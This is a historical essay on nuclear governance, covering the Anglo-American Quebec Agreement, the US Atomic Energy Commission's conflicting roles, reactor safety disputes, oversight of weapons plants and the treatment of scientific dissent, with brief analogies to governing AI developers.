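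The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. It also settled disputes about what the agreement meant, and it answered to the governments that had signed it. No court, legislature or neutral arbitrator had any role in the arrangement.

### How Britain gave its consent

The Americans asked for Britain's view before they used the bomb. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, the British military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that Washington would soon need it. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) traces the request through the British files. Churchill took nearly three weeks to send a short reply, then almost a month to return the draft orders for Wilson, and initialled the final version on 1 July. Three days later Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee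 took note, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Britain attached no conditions about targets or warnings, and it consented twelve days before the first test, when nobody yet knew that the bomb would work.

Some of the few British officials who knew about the bomb had serious doubts. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, told Churchill in March 1944 that the choice was between international control and an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted the War Cabinet and the military chiefs fully briefed. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" in the margin. In 1945 Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, raised the idea of giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning with Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, on his own initiative. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister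 days before the bombing of Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so easily. Margaret Gowing and John Ehrman, who wrote the official British histories, thought that British leaders knew their opinion would make no difference. Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argued that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union after the war. Hymans thinks Churchill had not grasped how much the bomb would change until 22 July, when he read the full report of the test. Hymans' explanation best fits the slow replies. On all three accounts, Churchill held the British veto but had no wish to use it. The Americans honoured the clause when they lost nothing by doing so, and nobody can know what they would have done if Britain had refused. Hymans finds it hard to imagine that Britain could have stopped them.

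The clause on sharing information also held during the war, and Churchill was the stricter partner. In early 1945 Anderson, and then the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, urged him to offer France some assurance about its place in atomic energy, since French scientists held important patents and had worked with the British team. Churchill refused each time.

### The quarrel over cooperation

Churchill had tried to make the partnership permanent. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt initialled an aide-mémoire, a short note of what they had agreed, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They agreed that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. They rejected an international agreement on the bomb and ordered enquiries about the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had argued for one. They also wrote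 that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against Japan.

Roosevelt died the following April, and the American officials responsible for the bomb found that they had no authenticated copy of the note, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. In July 1945 Churchill enclosed a photograph of it, which a trusted officer had brought from London, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

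Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, met Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, in November 1945, and they signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months they were arguing about what the phrase meant. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later described the dispute for his superiors in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. By his account, Attlee told Truman that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him that it meant helping Britain build a plutonium reactor, and he had not signed the memorandum on that understanding.

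The negotiators also tried to replace the Quebec Agreement with a new one. But the United Nations Charter, which had just come into force, required members to register their treaties. The American members of the committee worried that registration would make the terms public and upset the UN talks on international control. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans answered that this too would change the basis of cooperation, so the governments would still have to report it.

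Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian agency to run the American programme. The Act also barred the exchange of information with any other country on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress resolved that effective safeguards against destructive use were in place. American officials had to obey the Act regardless of what Roosevelt had signed.

Indirect evidence suggests that most of the legislators who voted for the Act did not know about the Quebec Agreement. Six months after it became law, Dean Acheson of the State Department told the Combined Policy Committee that it might yet become necessary to inform the relevant committees of Congress about the wartime arrangements, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). Donald Maclean, a British official and Soviet spy, was one of the diplomats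 who kept the record of that meeting, so Moscow may well have learned of the terms before most of the Senate did.

### Uranium and the modus vivendi

Uranium ore was the one thing Britain still had that the Americans needed. In 1944 the two governments had set up a joint trust to buy it, and from July 1946 they divided new supplies equally. Britain had no large plants to use its share, so about 3,200 tons piled up there while the American bomb programme ran short.

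By November 1947 two influential Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, knew about the consent clause and wanted it removed. They discussed it with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, and James Forrestal, the secretary of defence. In *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, Forrestal wrongly described the clause as requiring Canada's consent as well as Britain's. Lovett wanted to scrap the clause, move most of the British ore across the Atlantic and secure future supplies. Vandenberg said he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett failed. Britain was then close to bankruptcy and hoping for Marshall Plan aid.

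Lovett did not want to use the aid as leverage. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he told his colleagues that no British government could be expected to sell uranium on such terms. But he also warned them that Congress might impose those terms itself if the talks dragged on.

The British negotiators arrived in December with instructions from their Cabinet not to give up any ore. They went home halfway through the talks and came back ready to agree. On 7 January 1948 the committee approved a modus vivendi, a temporary working arrangement. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the consent clause. The United States got all the output of the Belgian Congo, the main source of ore, for two years, and a large part of the British stockpile. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed.

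Two weeks later Lovett told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the information terms seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). He had reason to make the deal sound good to legislators who had demanded it, but Arneson also describes the United States sharing less than Britain wanted. Lovett said the modus vivendi did not need Senate approval because it was an informal, interim arrangement, recorded as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. Less than two years earlier, the Americans had refused to let the British use the committee's minutes to continue the partnership.

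Britain tried once more to secure a say in the use of the bomb. In late November 1950, during the Korean War, remarks by Truman at a press conference led newspapers to report that he was considering using the bomb in China, and Attlee flew to Washington. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records that on 7 December Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman said no, because writing it down would not make a man's word any better. The next day his advisers reminded him of the trouble the Quebec clause had caused, and the joint communiqué expressed only a wish to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their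 own files.

### Why the promises lapsed

Because the promises were secret, they gained no defenders. Congress had not seen the agreement and could not take account of it. Attlee could not appeal to the public over the breach because the public did not know the agreement existed, so he complained to Truman by private telegram. Britain did not publish the Quebec Agreement until 1954. In April of that year Churchill, prime minister again, was still telling the Commons that he would seek permission to publish the 1948 terms only if the opposition wanted it (Hansard 1954).

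The promises also depended on Roosevelt and Churchill personally, because Roosevelt never submitted the agreement to the Senate. By the end of July 1945, Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office. Truman did not openly repudiate what Roosevelt had signed, but he interpreted the commitment to cooperate narrowly, and the 1946 Act then left him little room to interpret it more broadly.

A public treaty might have lasted longer, but it would not have given Britain much to bargain with. Britain delivered its side of the deal first, and its scientists could not take back what they had shared when the Americans stopped sharing. The Americans had promised to do things later, when they no longer needed British help. Hymans thinks Britain still had considerable influence in the spring and summer of 1944, while American ideas about the bomb were unsettled, but Churchill would not let his officials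 use it. That May he told Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser, that he had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us".

The uranium ore was an exception, but it supports this explanation. The Americans reopened negotiations in 1947 largely because they wanted ore that was in Britain. Britain still depended on the United States for money and defence, however. It got some information in exchange for the uranium but could not keep its veto.

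### Whether Britain lost by merging

Arneson argued that the Quebec Agreement was meant only to produce a bomb quickly during the war. This is reasonable for some of its promises but wrong for the consent clause, which would have mattered most to Britain in 1946. The preamble supports his reading, as does the fifth promise, which was about finishing the project. But Roosevelt and Churchill put no end date on the consent clause, and at Hyde Park they expressly extended their collaboration into peacetime.

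Britain also gained from the merger. It could hardly have paid for its own plants in 1943, and without the merger it might have had no part in the American project and no bomb of its own until much later. British scientists came home with experience that helped their country test its first bomb in October 1952. Hymans credits joint control of the uranium trust with keeping the partnership alive after the 1946 Act. The end of the Quebec Agreement also freed Britain, since the president lost his say over its commercial use of atomic energy. The consent clause had bound both sides, so Britain would have needed American permission to use its own bomb. A Cabinet committee had approved that bomb in January 1947, a year before the clause ended.

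Merging was probably still the better choice for Britain in 1943, but its gains came from its scientists' work and the ore it held, and very little came from the promise of a veto. The veto was a promise between the two governments, so they could cancel it together without asking the countries that either might bomb. If a small AI developer joined a larger one in return for a private veto over military uses, the two could likewise cancel it without asking the public. Before its researchers moved, the small developer would also have to decide what to hold back.

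## The US Atomic Energy Commission as both builder and regulator

The 1946 law that cut Britain off from American atomic information also created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five civilian members and what amounted to a state monopoly. The AEC made the bombs, owned the nuclear fuel and decided who could see the data, and no company could use atomic energy commercially. For the next 28 years it was the nearest thing the United States had to a single peacetime programme for a dangerous technology.

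The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, a change Congress made largely for prestige. Forecasts showed no urgent need for atomic power, according to Walker and Wellock (2010) in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, but officials feared that the Soviet Union would develop it first. The Act also left the AEC with three jobs: building weapons, encouraging a nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry. Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history for the AEC's successor, conclude that a single agency could not do all three. The AEC put weapons and promotion first, and gradually lost the public's trust as a result.

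The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to protect safety, which is a firmer commitment than anything the AI companies have offered. But it also had strong reasons to neglect that duty.

### A reactor near Detroit

Early commissioners worried more about regulating the industry too heavily than too lightly. Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill atomic power at birth. A company needed only "reasonable assurance" of safety to start building a plant, and could settle the remaining questions before applying for a second licence to operate it.

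In January 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, told the AEC privately that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he had already accepted an invitation to the ground-breaking. The commissioners approved the permit in August, three to one. When the governor of Michigan asked to see the advisers' report, the AEC refused.

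Labour unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor, and some of the fuel melted. The accident caused no known harm to the public, but it made the advisers' caution look sensible.

The AEC's main overseer was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress. Its chairman, Clinton Anderson, was furious about the secret report. In 1957 he pushed through a law that gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, made its licensing reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which would have the government insure reactor owners against the cost of a serious accident.

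But the Joint Committee also wanted more reactors, and faster. In 1956 two of its members tried to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The outsiders with the most power over the AEC therefore usually pushed it to develop reactors, which it was already doing.

Anderson's staff also considered giving regulation to a separate agency but decided against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. A government that merged its AI developers would face a similar shortage, since many of the people best able to judge the models work for the companies that make them.

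### Safety rules from inside the Commission

The AEC's defenders can point out that nobody had to force it to think about accidents. In its first year it set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller, and by 1950 the committee had a rule of thumb for how far people should live from a reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A test reactor of 10,000 kilowatts needed an empty circle one mile in radius. A modern power reactor, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would have needed a radius of about 17 miles, which would have ruled out most sites near the customers.

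In the early 1950s the AEC put a prototype submarine reactor inside a huge steel sphere at West Milton, New York, because the site was too close to people for distance alone to protect them. This was the first containment building, and commercial plants later adopted the idea. As plants got larger and were built closer to cities, regulators came to depend less on distance and more on containment.

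In 1966 the AEC's own advisers pressed for a study of what would happen if the core of a very large reactor melted. The task force reported in 1967 that if the emergency cooling failed, molten fuel might break through the containment. Manufacturers thought they knew enough to build reactors in the middle of cities, but the advisers and the AEC's regulatory staff disagreed, and the AEC kept an informal ban on city sites.

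The best evidence for these rules comes from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. The AEC had approved the plant's construction a decade earlier. The containment held, and Walker and Wellock report that less than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.)

The AEC staff who wrote the rules had some protection from those who promoted reactors. The advisory committee had legal status from 1957. In 1961 the AEC moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran the rest of the agency, and in 1963 it put them in separate offices, according to a history of the AEC in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents. But the regulators still answered to the same five commissioners and had little control over the money for safety research.

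### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms go on decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency core-cooling system has about a minute to flood the core again before the fuel is badly damaged. Once the advisers had shown that containment might fail, public safety depended on this system, which nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

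The AEC planned to run a safety experiment at a special reactor in Idaho. An official history kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes years of delay. The AEC changed the experiment's purpose in 1967, which held up construction for about two years. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, managed the work badly. The Bureau of the Budget limited spending on safety research, and the AEC's reactor development division, which controlled the money, spent a growing share of it on fast breeder reactors. Tests planned for 1971 slipped to late 1974. The regulatory staff could not always find out what the experiments cost or when they would happen, and the division ignored their request for a study of reactors that could survive a meltdown.

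Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real core. They drained the model and injected emergency water, but steam pressure kept the water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had caused the leak. The computer programs used to predict accidents had wrongly predicted what would happen in the model. The tests did not prove that real emergency systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

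The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished its study, it published "interim acceptance criteria" that every plant's cooling system had to meet, including a limit on how hot the fuel's metal casing could get. Walker and Wellock write that some plants would have to run at lower power to comply. But *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written during the dispute, calls the criteria "remarkably convenient" for an industry whose plants could all satisfy them.

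Some of the AEC's own experts disagreed with the criteria. In June of that year, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, specialists on the regulatory staff, had warned that the calculations were not reliable enough to justify licences. At the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, researchers heated fuel rods and found that they swelled, buckled and burst hundreds of degrees below the permitted temperature. The official calculations assumed that the core would keep its shape, but swollen rods leave less room for water to pass between them. The AEC stopped funding the Oak Ridge tests in the same month. William Cottrell, who directed the laboratory's safety research, wrote that his colleagues were "astounded", because nobody really knew what would happen in a core that had lost its coolant.

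The public found out mainly through the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969. Dan Ford, a young economist, had persuaded its members to challenge a new plant near Boston. They were not reactor specialists. The physicist Henry Kendall later admitted that when the group published its first report, he had not known the basic differences between the two main kinds of reactor. But he and his colleagues could check the physics. In November 1971 they visited Oak Ridge, were surprised that the scientists there largely agreed with them, and came home with a pile of AEC documents.

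Objectors had little chance of raising the cooling criteria in ordinary licensing cases. In one case, described in a court ruling on Justia, the licensing board rejected 17 of the objectors' 31 contentions and set aside ten more because they challenged the AEC's rules rather than the particular plant. The AEC finally agreed to hold a national hearing on the criteria, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973, with 135 days of hearings and a record of more than 22,000 pages.

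The hearing exposed the disagreement inside the AEC, because outsiders could question the agency's staff and laboratory scientists in public. The advisory committee did not attend. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), its chairman, C. P. Siess, told the AEC that neither its members nor its staff should take part in person, since the committee gave the public only written reports that all its members could agree on. This protected the committee's reputation for unanimity, but it meant that nobody could ask its members where they disagreed.

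In December 1973 the AEC issued somewhat stricter final rules, including a temperature limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, down from 2,300. It had refused a request from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader to close or slow down twenty plants in the meantime. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records.

Later evidence was more favourable to the AEC than the hearing had been. When the Idaho reactor finally ran a full test in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. At Three Mile Island the emergency system started as designed, but operators who misunderstood what was happening reduced its flow. The critics were right that the AEC did not know whether the system would work, but they had no proof that it would fail. The AEC owned the laboratories, so nearly everyone who had run the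 experiments worked for it, and without the hearing their doubts might not have become public.

### What happened to the objectors

The AEC had withdrawn the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. It used less formal methods on later critics.

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the AEC-funded Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. In 1969 they claimed that if everyone in the country received the radiation dose that the rules allowed, 17,000 more people a year would get cancer. They later raised the figure to 32,000. The AEC replied that the limit applied to people living beside a plant and that the whole population could not possibly receive that dose. Most radiation experts agreed that the two men had greatly overstated the danger. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed to cut the permitted emissions by a factor of about 100, hoping to reassure the public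 and win the argument.

Tamplin lost most of his research staff, and the AEC later ended the funding for Gofman's cancer research. Both men called this punishment, while the laboratory and the AEC blamed tight budgets. Both had left Livermore by the mid-1970s. Their employer was also the main funder of their kind of research, so it did not need to fire them.

Alvin Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge since 1955 and strongly supported nuclear power, but he pressed Washington to take reactor safety more seriously. He later recalled that Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee that oversaw the AEC, had told him that if he was worried about safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost the directorship in 1973, though safety was probably not the only reason, since he had also championed a rival to the fast breeder. He soon found a job in the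 White House, running an energy research office.

### The split of 1974

By 1971 the AEC was losing disputes in court and with state officials. That July a federal court ruled that its approach to environmental law made "a mockery" of the statute. In 1972 the AEC had to abandon its plan to bury nuclear waste in an old Kansas salt mine because state officials' doubts about the site had proved sound. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in the summer of 1971, told the industry not to expect the AEC to keep fighting its battles and said the agency should act as a referee.

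Schlesinger could not separate the AEC's role as regulator from its role as builder. Critics had long compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but the 1973 oil crisis gave President Nixon a different reason to break up the AEC. He wanted a new agency that would concentrate on licensing and so, presumably, license plants faster. The split therefore had support both from people who thought the AEC regulated too leniently and from people who thought it licensed plants too slowly.

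President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the weapons work. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. These dates are from Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The Act also required company directors and senior officers to tell the NRC about any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, with a civil penalty for those who knowingly failed to do so, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (2002).

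Splitting the AEC did not stop accidents. Two months after the NRC opened, a worker's candle started a fire that nearly disabled the safety equipment at an Alabama plant. Before Three Mile Island, other plants had suffered similar malfunctions, and nobody had put the reports together. But the NRC had no duty to promote the industry, and it took steps that an agency with that duty would have found much harder to take. In January 1979 it withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a study begun under the AEC, which had called the risks of nuclear power very small. After Three Mile Island it stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and placed at least two resident inspectors at every site.

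### The weapons plants

The 1974 Act did not change how the weapons plants were overseen. The AEC had never licensed its own plants, as it did other people's reactors, and its successors continued to own the plants, hire contractors to run them, write the safety rules and check compliance. Most of the work was secret. A single AI programme of the kind Aschenbrenner describes, with a few contractors in guarded buildings, would look more like these plants than like the licensed power industry.

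The best-known result is the Green Run of 2 December 1949, when workers at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive gas at night. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories, which officials believed were processing fuel soon after it left the reactor. Hanford normally let its fuel cool for about three months so that most of the iodine would decay, but this batch had cooled for only 16 days, and the operators left the filters off. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, roughly 400 times as much as at Three Mile Island, and wind and rain spread it in ways the planners had not expected. Nobody warned the people who lived downwind, and they learned of the release in 1986, when the Department of Energy released thousands of pages of old records under public pressure.

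The Green Run was an experiment, and the officials who approved it did not need permission from anyone whose job was to protect the public. Hanford's ordinary production released more iodine-131, nearly 700,000 curies between 1944 and 1947, mostly before the AEC existed.

At Rocky Flats, near Denver, contractors shaped plutonium into the cores of bombs. Plutonium burned in serious fires there in 1957 and 1969, and drums of contaminated oil leaked into the soil for years. The plant's managers told neighbours very little. Environmental law eventually allowed outsiders to intervene, because a federal court ruled in 1984 that hazardous-waste rules applied to the Department of Energy's weapons plants too. On 6 June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the government-owned plant to find out what was happening there. Managers had let the FBI in for what they thought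 was a briefing on terrorism. The plant stopped making bomb cores that year and never resumed. In 1992 Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a watchdog over the Department of Energy. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The Board can hold hearings, demand documents and station inspectors at the plants. It sends formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must answer them publicly. The Board cannot license, fine or close a plant, and the secretary may reject its advice after giving reasons. Its influence depends on seeing what happens inside the plants and telling the public about it.

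### The two watchdogs today

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and limited reviews of new reactors to 18 months. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order said that the United States had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 but had since brought only two newer ones into service, and it blamed the regulator. It also pressed the NRC to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, in support of a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. This restores part of the mixed mandate that Congress split up in 1974.

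The White House said the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners. Three weeks later Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had no cause and had broken the law. The dismissal weakens the NRC as a source of outside oversight.

The NRC has since changed many of its rules. Its new licensing path for advanced reactors, finished in March 2026, omits a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and relies on the general radiation standards instead (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). New rules for contested licensing hearings set strict deadlines and end the staff's duty to compile a file of documents for objectors. The NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers (*Navigating Nuclear*, The National Law Review, 2026), which would have made hearings harder for people like Dan Ford.

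In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the advisory committee whose suppressed report had caused the uproar of 1956. Under the new rule the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years. It would also lose its right to propose new regulations and receive an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's current chairman supports the change, and he has a reasonable case, since routine reviews take up experts' time. But in the 1960s the committee did its most valuable work by raising a question that the industry considered closed.

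Some new reactors will not need an NRC licence. Another of the May 2025 orders lets the Energy and Defense Departments authorise reactors on federal land under their own authority, and an official said that the NRC would have no direct role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run small reactors at military bases. For these reactors, the department that wants the electricity also decides whether the plant is safe, as the AEC once did.

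In October the NRC also finalised a rule letting developers use data from the two departments' projects when they apply for a commercial licence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that classified data could let companies avoid independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews and that applicants must meet all the same requirements. It may have fewer staff for those reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts.

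By August 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had one member out of five, according to a campaigners' appeal that nuclear-news reposted as *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). Without a quorum it cannot use its main power, which is to issue formal recommendations. That summer its chair told Congress that officials had denied the Board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases, as Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. The Department of Energy is meanwhile trying to produce more weapons, and Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says that the department's "Project Velocity" appears to be meant to weaken safety rules at the plants. These accounts come from the Board and from groups that want stronger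 oversight. The department may have security reasons for some of the refusals, which makes them harder to judge than the vacancies.

Congress has not repealed the law that created the Board, but administrations of both parties left its seats empty, and the department it oversees stopped answering some of its requests. A law that sets up a watchdog for a single AI programme could fail in the same way, unless it set out what happens if seats stay empty.

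## The hydrogen bomb dispute and the treatment of dissent in secret work

Gofman and Tamplin lost their research money, but they could argue with the AEC in public because they were talking about radiation from civilian power plants. Scientists who objected to the weapons themselves faced secrecy law as well as a hostile employer. The first sizeable group to object worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had finished most of its part of the Manhattan Project by the spring of 1945.

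### Two appeals from Chicago

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton brought the news to Chicago, where the Nobel laureate James Franck formed a committee of seven to study the question. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and Glenn Seaborg, who later ran the Atomic Energy Commission. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of their report, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017).

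In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued more from politics than from morality. They expected the American monopoly to last only a few years, because scientists in other countries knew the basic physics. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other governments distrust any American proposal for international control. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. Vaynman (2005) quotes their plea to treat its use as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

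Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific panel, whose members were Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, wrote that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and that scientists had no special competence in such political and military questions. The Interim Committee confirmed its advice on 21 June. So officials did consider a demonstration, although it is unclear whether Stimson, the secretary of war, ever read the report.

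Szilard then tried to reach the president directly with a petition. In a cover letter to colleagues at other laboratories (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded them that people were condemning ordinary Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and argued that the scientists would have less excuse for staying silent. His first draft of the petition asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war, but he softened it to win more signatures. He and 69 colleagues signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them.

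Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it through Colonel Kenneth Nichols to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves, who disliked Szilard, did not send it to Stimson's office until August, after the order to drop the bomb had gone out. Stimson's assistant filed the petition as secret, and according to the Nuclear Museum neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

The petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind, since his advisers had rejected a similar argument in June. But the signers could not publish it or take it to Congress, and they could reach the president only through the officer whose project they were criticising. They had more influence after the war, when they could speak publicly. Many of them campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress adopted in 1946, and Rabinowitch helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

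### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light atoms, and adding more fuel can increase its power almost without limit.

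The General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the AEC on science, met on 29 and 30 October under Oppenheimer's chairmanship. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. They gave several reasons:

- Nobody knew how to build the weapon, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.
- Making tritium, one of the fuels, would use reactor capacity that could otherwise produce plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs.
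- So powerful a bomb would be useful mainly against large cities, so building it meant planning to kill civilians on a vast scale.
- If the Soviet Union built one anyway, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

The committee's members disagreed about what should happen next. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never produce the weapon and could set an example by holding back. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to build it. The committee did not oppose all nuclear weapons, and also recommended making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

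The five AEC commissioners also disagreed, and three opposed the programme. The commission sent Truman its members' views along with the committee's advice, and said the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in favour, argued that the Soviet Union would build the bomb whatever America did. On 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

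The design that the committee had doubted proved unworkable. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and Oppenheimer dropped his technical objections. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later sided with the committee. He argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test, relied on very large atomic bombs in the meantime, and still caught up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Sakharov's view counts against the hope of setting an example, but York's argument does not depend on Soviet restraint.

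Up to this point the official channel had worked far better for the advisers than it had for Szilard. They wrote what they thought, and the president received their advice and decided against it. Oppenheimer and the other committee members kept their posts.

### The hearing of 1954

In November 1953 William Borden, who had run the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman and an old opponent of Oppenheimer's, let him choose between giving up his consulting contract and facing a hearing, and Oppenheimer chose the hearing.

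Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, was now the AEC's general manager and signed the letter of charges. Nearly all of the 24 charges concerned Oppenheimer's ties to Communist friends and relatives, mostly before and during the war, and what he had told security officers about them. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb both before and after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

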